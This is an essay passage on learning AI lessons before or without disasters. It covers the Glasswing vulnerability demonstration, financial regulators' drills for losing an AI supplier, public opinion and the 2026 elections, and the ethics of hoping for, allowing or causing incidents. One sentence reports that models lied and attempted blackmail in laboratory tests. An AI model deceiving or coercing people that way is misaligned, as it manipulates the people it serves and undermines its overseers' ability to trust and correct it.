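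The demonstration carried some risk, since unauthorised users reportedly gained access to the model. It also revealed flaws faster than people could deal with them. According to the Bank of England, by 22 May Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and reported 1,596 to its maintainers. The White House initially opposed giving the model to more organisations. In June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150.

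Hacking is also unusually easy to demonstrate. A software company can confirm a flaw within hours, and the person who found it need not harm anyone. Nobody could safely make and release a deadly virus to prove that a model can design one. Models have already lied and attempted blackmail in laboratory tests without alarming many people, because it was unclear what the behaviour meant. No demonstration can show what ten years of AI will do to schools. For these dangers, society will have less convincing evidence before the harm begins.

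### Rehearsing the loss of a supplier

The loss of an AI supplier is easier to rehearse, because a firm can stop using the supplier for a while. In the invented early year, customers lost $30 million of work each day of the outage. A one-day drill would cost them about the same, which is less than 4% of the $830 million that the three-week outage cost, and they could hold it on a quiet day. They would find out which tools break and whether their backup contracts work, but not whether a rival could serve everybody at once, unless many of them held the drill together.

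Financial regulators have the most experience of joint drills, and two British ones taught useful lessons without a real failure. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2022 drill in which firms had to work out what would happen if data in a payment system became corrupted. They had to plan how to send payments by another route and how to limit the harm to customers whose money did not arrive, for example by lending to them. As a result, the Bank revised its standard for how much disruption to payments is acceptable. In 2024 the industry rehearsed a total shutdown and restart of the financial sector, as the Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024) explains.

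This work has only begun to include AI suppliers. Gerace (2026), in *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*, reported in January that a committee of MPs wanted regulators to run stress tests for AI and to bring major AI firms under oversight by the end of the year. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank of England was waiting to see what happened. The Bank planned to focus its AI tests on "herding", in which AI systems make many investors sell at once.

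The Bank launched a test in April 2026 that comes closer to the three-week outage. Firms must work out how they would cope with the loss of a cloud company or another outside supplier, and the Bank will publish the findings in summer 2027. In July the British government placed parts of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle under direct supervision as "critical third parties", according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. It expected to add others, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the first list. The European Union has designated Google's cloud business under a similar law (Graf and Romero Garcia, 2026, *Build financial resilience with AI-powered tabletop exercises on Google Cloud*).

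The American securities industry held a three-day exercise for more than 1,000 people. Protiviti's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VIII After-Action Report* lists a hurricane, a cut undersea cable, a failure of market infrastructure and a cyberattack, but not the loss of an AI model. No regulator seems to have published findings from a drill that simulated losing an AI developer as a supplier.

Such a drill would have plenty to test. In an international survey reported by Global News, 76% of respondents from the financial industry relied on OpenAI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report a working group's view that trouble could spread between firms within minutes of a supplier's outage. Banks are also starting to use models from a few developers to find and repair security flaws, so an outage could weaken their defences just when they were busy with something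 else. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, points out that a supplier might also shut down a shared service as a precaution.

KPMG (2026) found that more than nine in ten banking executives believed they could withstand a large AI disruption, though about half had run only one test of such an event and more than a quarter had run none. KPMG sells advice on this kind of risk, so it has a reason to stress the gap between confidence and testing. But research on near misses would predict this pattern in firms that have come through many short outages unharmed.

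A drill can reveal a problem without leading anyone to fix it. In 2019 the US government spent months simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. The exercise, Crimson Contagion, showed that agencies did not know who was in charge and that medical supplies would run short. COVID-19 exposed the same problems a few months later.

South Korean officials did better with a much smaller exercise. In December 2019 they rehearsed the arrival of an unknown pneumonia from China, and within weeks they were using the testing methods they had worked out. They already had the laboratories and legal powers that the country had created after MERS. The rehearsal may therefore have been useful partly because a real outbreak had come first, which favours early incidents. Regulators could replace some of the motivation that an incident provides by publishing the results of drills and making them compulsory,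 whereas participation in the Bank of England's current test is voluntary.

### Concern without a catastrophe

Fear can also grow without an incident. In 2026 some people who want to stop dangerous AI argued that political action does not require a catastrophe. In their experience, concern had been growing for more than fifteen years, and very fast since January. They thought most people were inattentive rather than indifferent, so public statements and smaller events could persuade them. Job losses, they argued, might also create pressure for limits on AI even if no system ever escaped control.

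They also thought people were comparing AI with the wrong disasters. A politician could wait for a plane crash before improving air safety, because they were unlikely to die in it. An AI disaster might kill everyone, perhaps with no smaller disaster first. Leaders who understood this would treat the risk like the threat of war, much as governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

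The nuclear comparison offers only limited hope of learning the lessons without an incident. Once the British and American governments understood that a bomb was possible, they hurried to build it before Germany could. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they favoured nuclear disarmament but could not agree on terms. They set up an emergency hotline and banned most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, within a year of coming close to war over Cuba. Governments took the danger seriously once they understood it, but the near miss seems to have helped them cooperate.

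Another objection is that people respond to what they feel and forecasts rarely make them feel anything, but a fictional incident can also move people to act. In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether it could happen. Fifteen months later he signed a directive on protecting government computers. The film did much less to protect other computers, many of which were still vulnerable to the Morris worm in 1988.

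Opinion polls partly support the idea that concern is rising by itself. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. ChatGPT came out in that period, but no catastrophe happened. The figure then stayed at about half until 2025, so concern has risen in jumps and might stall again. In 2026, according to GZERO Media, only a minority of voters viewed AI positively and growing numbers feared for their jobs. CSIS reports that Americans overwhelmingly wanted the federal government to regulate AI, even if that slowed innovation.

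The elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because voters had to weigh AI against everything else they cared about. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that wanted stricter safety rules did well, those backed by the AI industry did poorly, and strong legislation became much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

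AI became a national political issue without a catastrophe, which is a real success for the theory, but incidents did contribute. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were responsible for a good deal of the worry about children and chatbots. Voters were also responding to harms they could already see. A Congress elected because of concern about electricity bills may pass good laws about data centres and do nothing about a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

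### Being glad, hoping, allowing and causing

Even if some lessons can only come from an incident, people's attitude towards the incident still matters. Patel was glad about the timing of a dispute that had already begun. Such gladness harms nobody and is compatible with regret. A South Korean doctor can be glad that MERS came before COVID-19 and still wish that its 38 victims had lived. The moral objection is that the people who are glad have seldom suffered the harm, and it is fair to ask whether they would say the same to someone who had. Gladness can also be premature. If the September ruling against Anthropic stands, Patel may wish the dispute had started later.

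Hoping for an incident is harder to defend, even though the hope does not cause one. Elmore, who sees disasters as what she is working to prevent, writes, "I will never hope for a disaster." The hope also shows some contempt for the public. Someone who held it would have to tell the survivors that experts had known of the danger but did not think people could understand it until some of them died. The hope may also do practical damage, because someone waiting for a disaster has less reason to explain the danger now, and few people would trust them to manage it. These objections do not apply to wishing for an unavoidable disaster to be small, because that is a wish for less harm.

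Allowing an incident means choosing not to prevent it. Philosophers have explored the case for doing so by imagining a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk for her hands would help her climb higher first, so the fall would kill her instead of breaking a few bones. On these assumptions, it is wrong to give her the chalk. Someone might similarly argue against fixing the small faults of today's AI, because the repairs would only lead people to trust it with more before it fails.

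The conclusion follows for the climber, but it is not clear that AI fits the assumptions behind it. Nobody knows that a catastrophe is certain, and some safety work makes one less likely instead of merely postponing it. The climber also chose to climb, while a patient harmed by a faulty model never agreed to be harmed so that others could learn. Anyone who knows of a dangerous fault can usually report it, and others can then learn much of the same lesson without anyone being hurt.

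Consent also explains why some setbacks are more acceptable to allow than others. A government that declines to rescue a failing AI developer lets investors lose money they knowingly put at risk. Customers and employees took on less of that risk, so the government still has a reason to keep the service running while they make other plans.

Causing an incident is the worst of the four, because it uses people as a means without their consent. It also assumes that whoever causes the incident can control what happens next, which nobody can. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, Robert Morris released his worm to show how poor computer network security was. He meant it to spread without disrupting anyone's work, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself. A bank can learn something similar about its weaknesses by switching off its own AI supplier for a morning, and it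 can switch the supplier back on afterwards.
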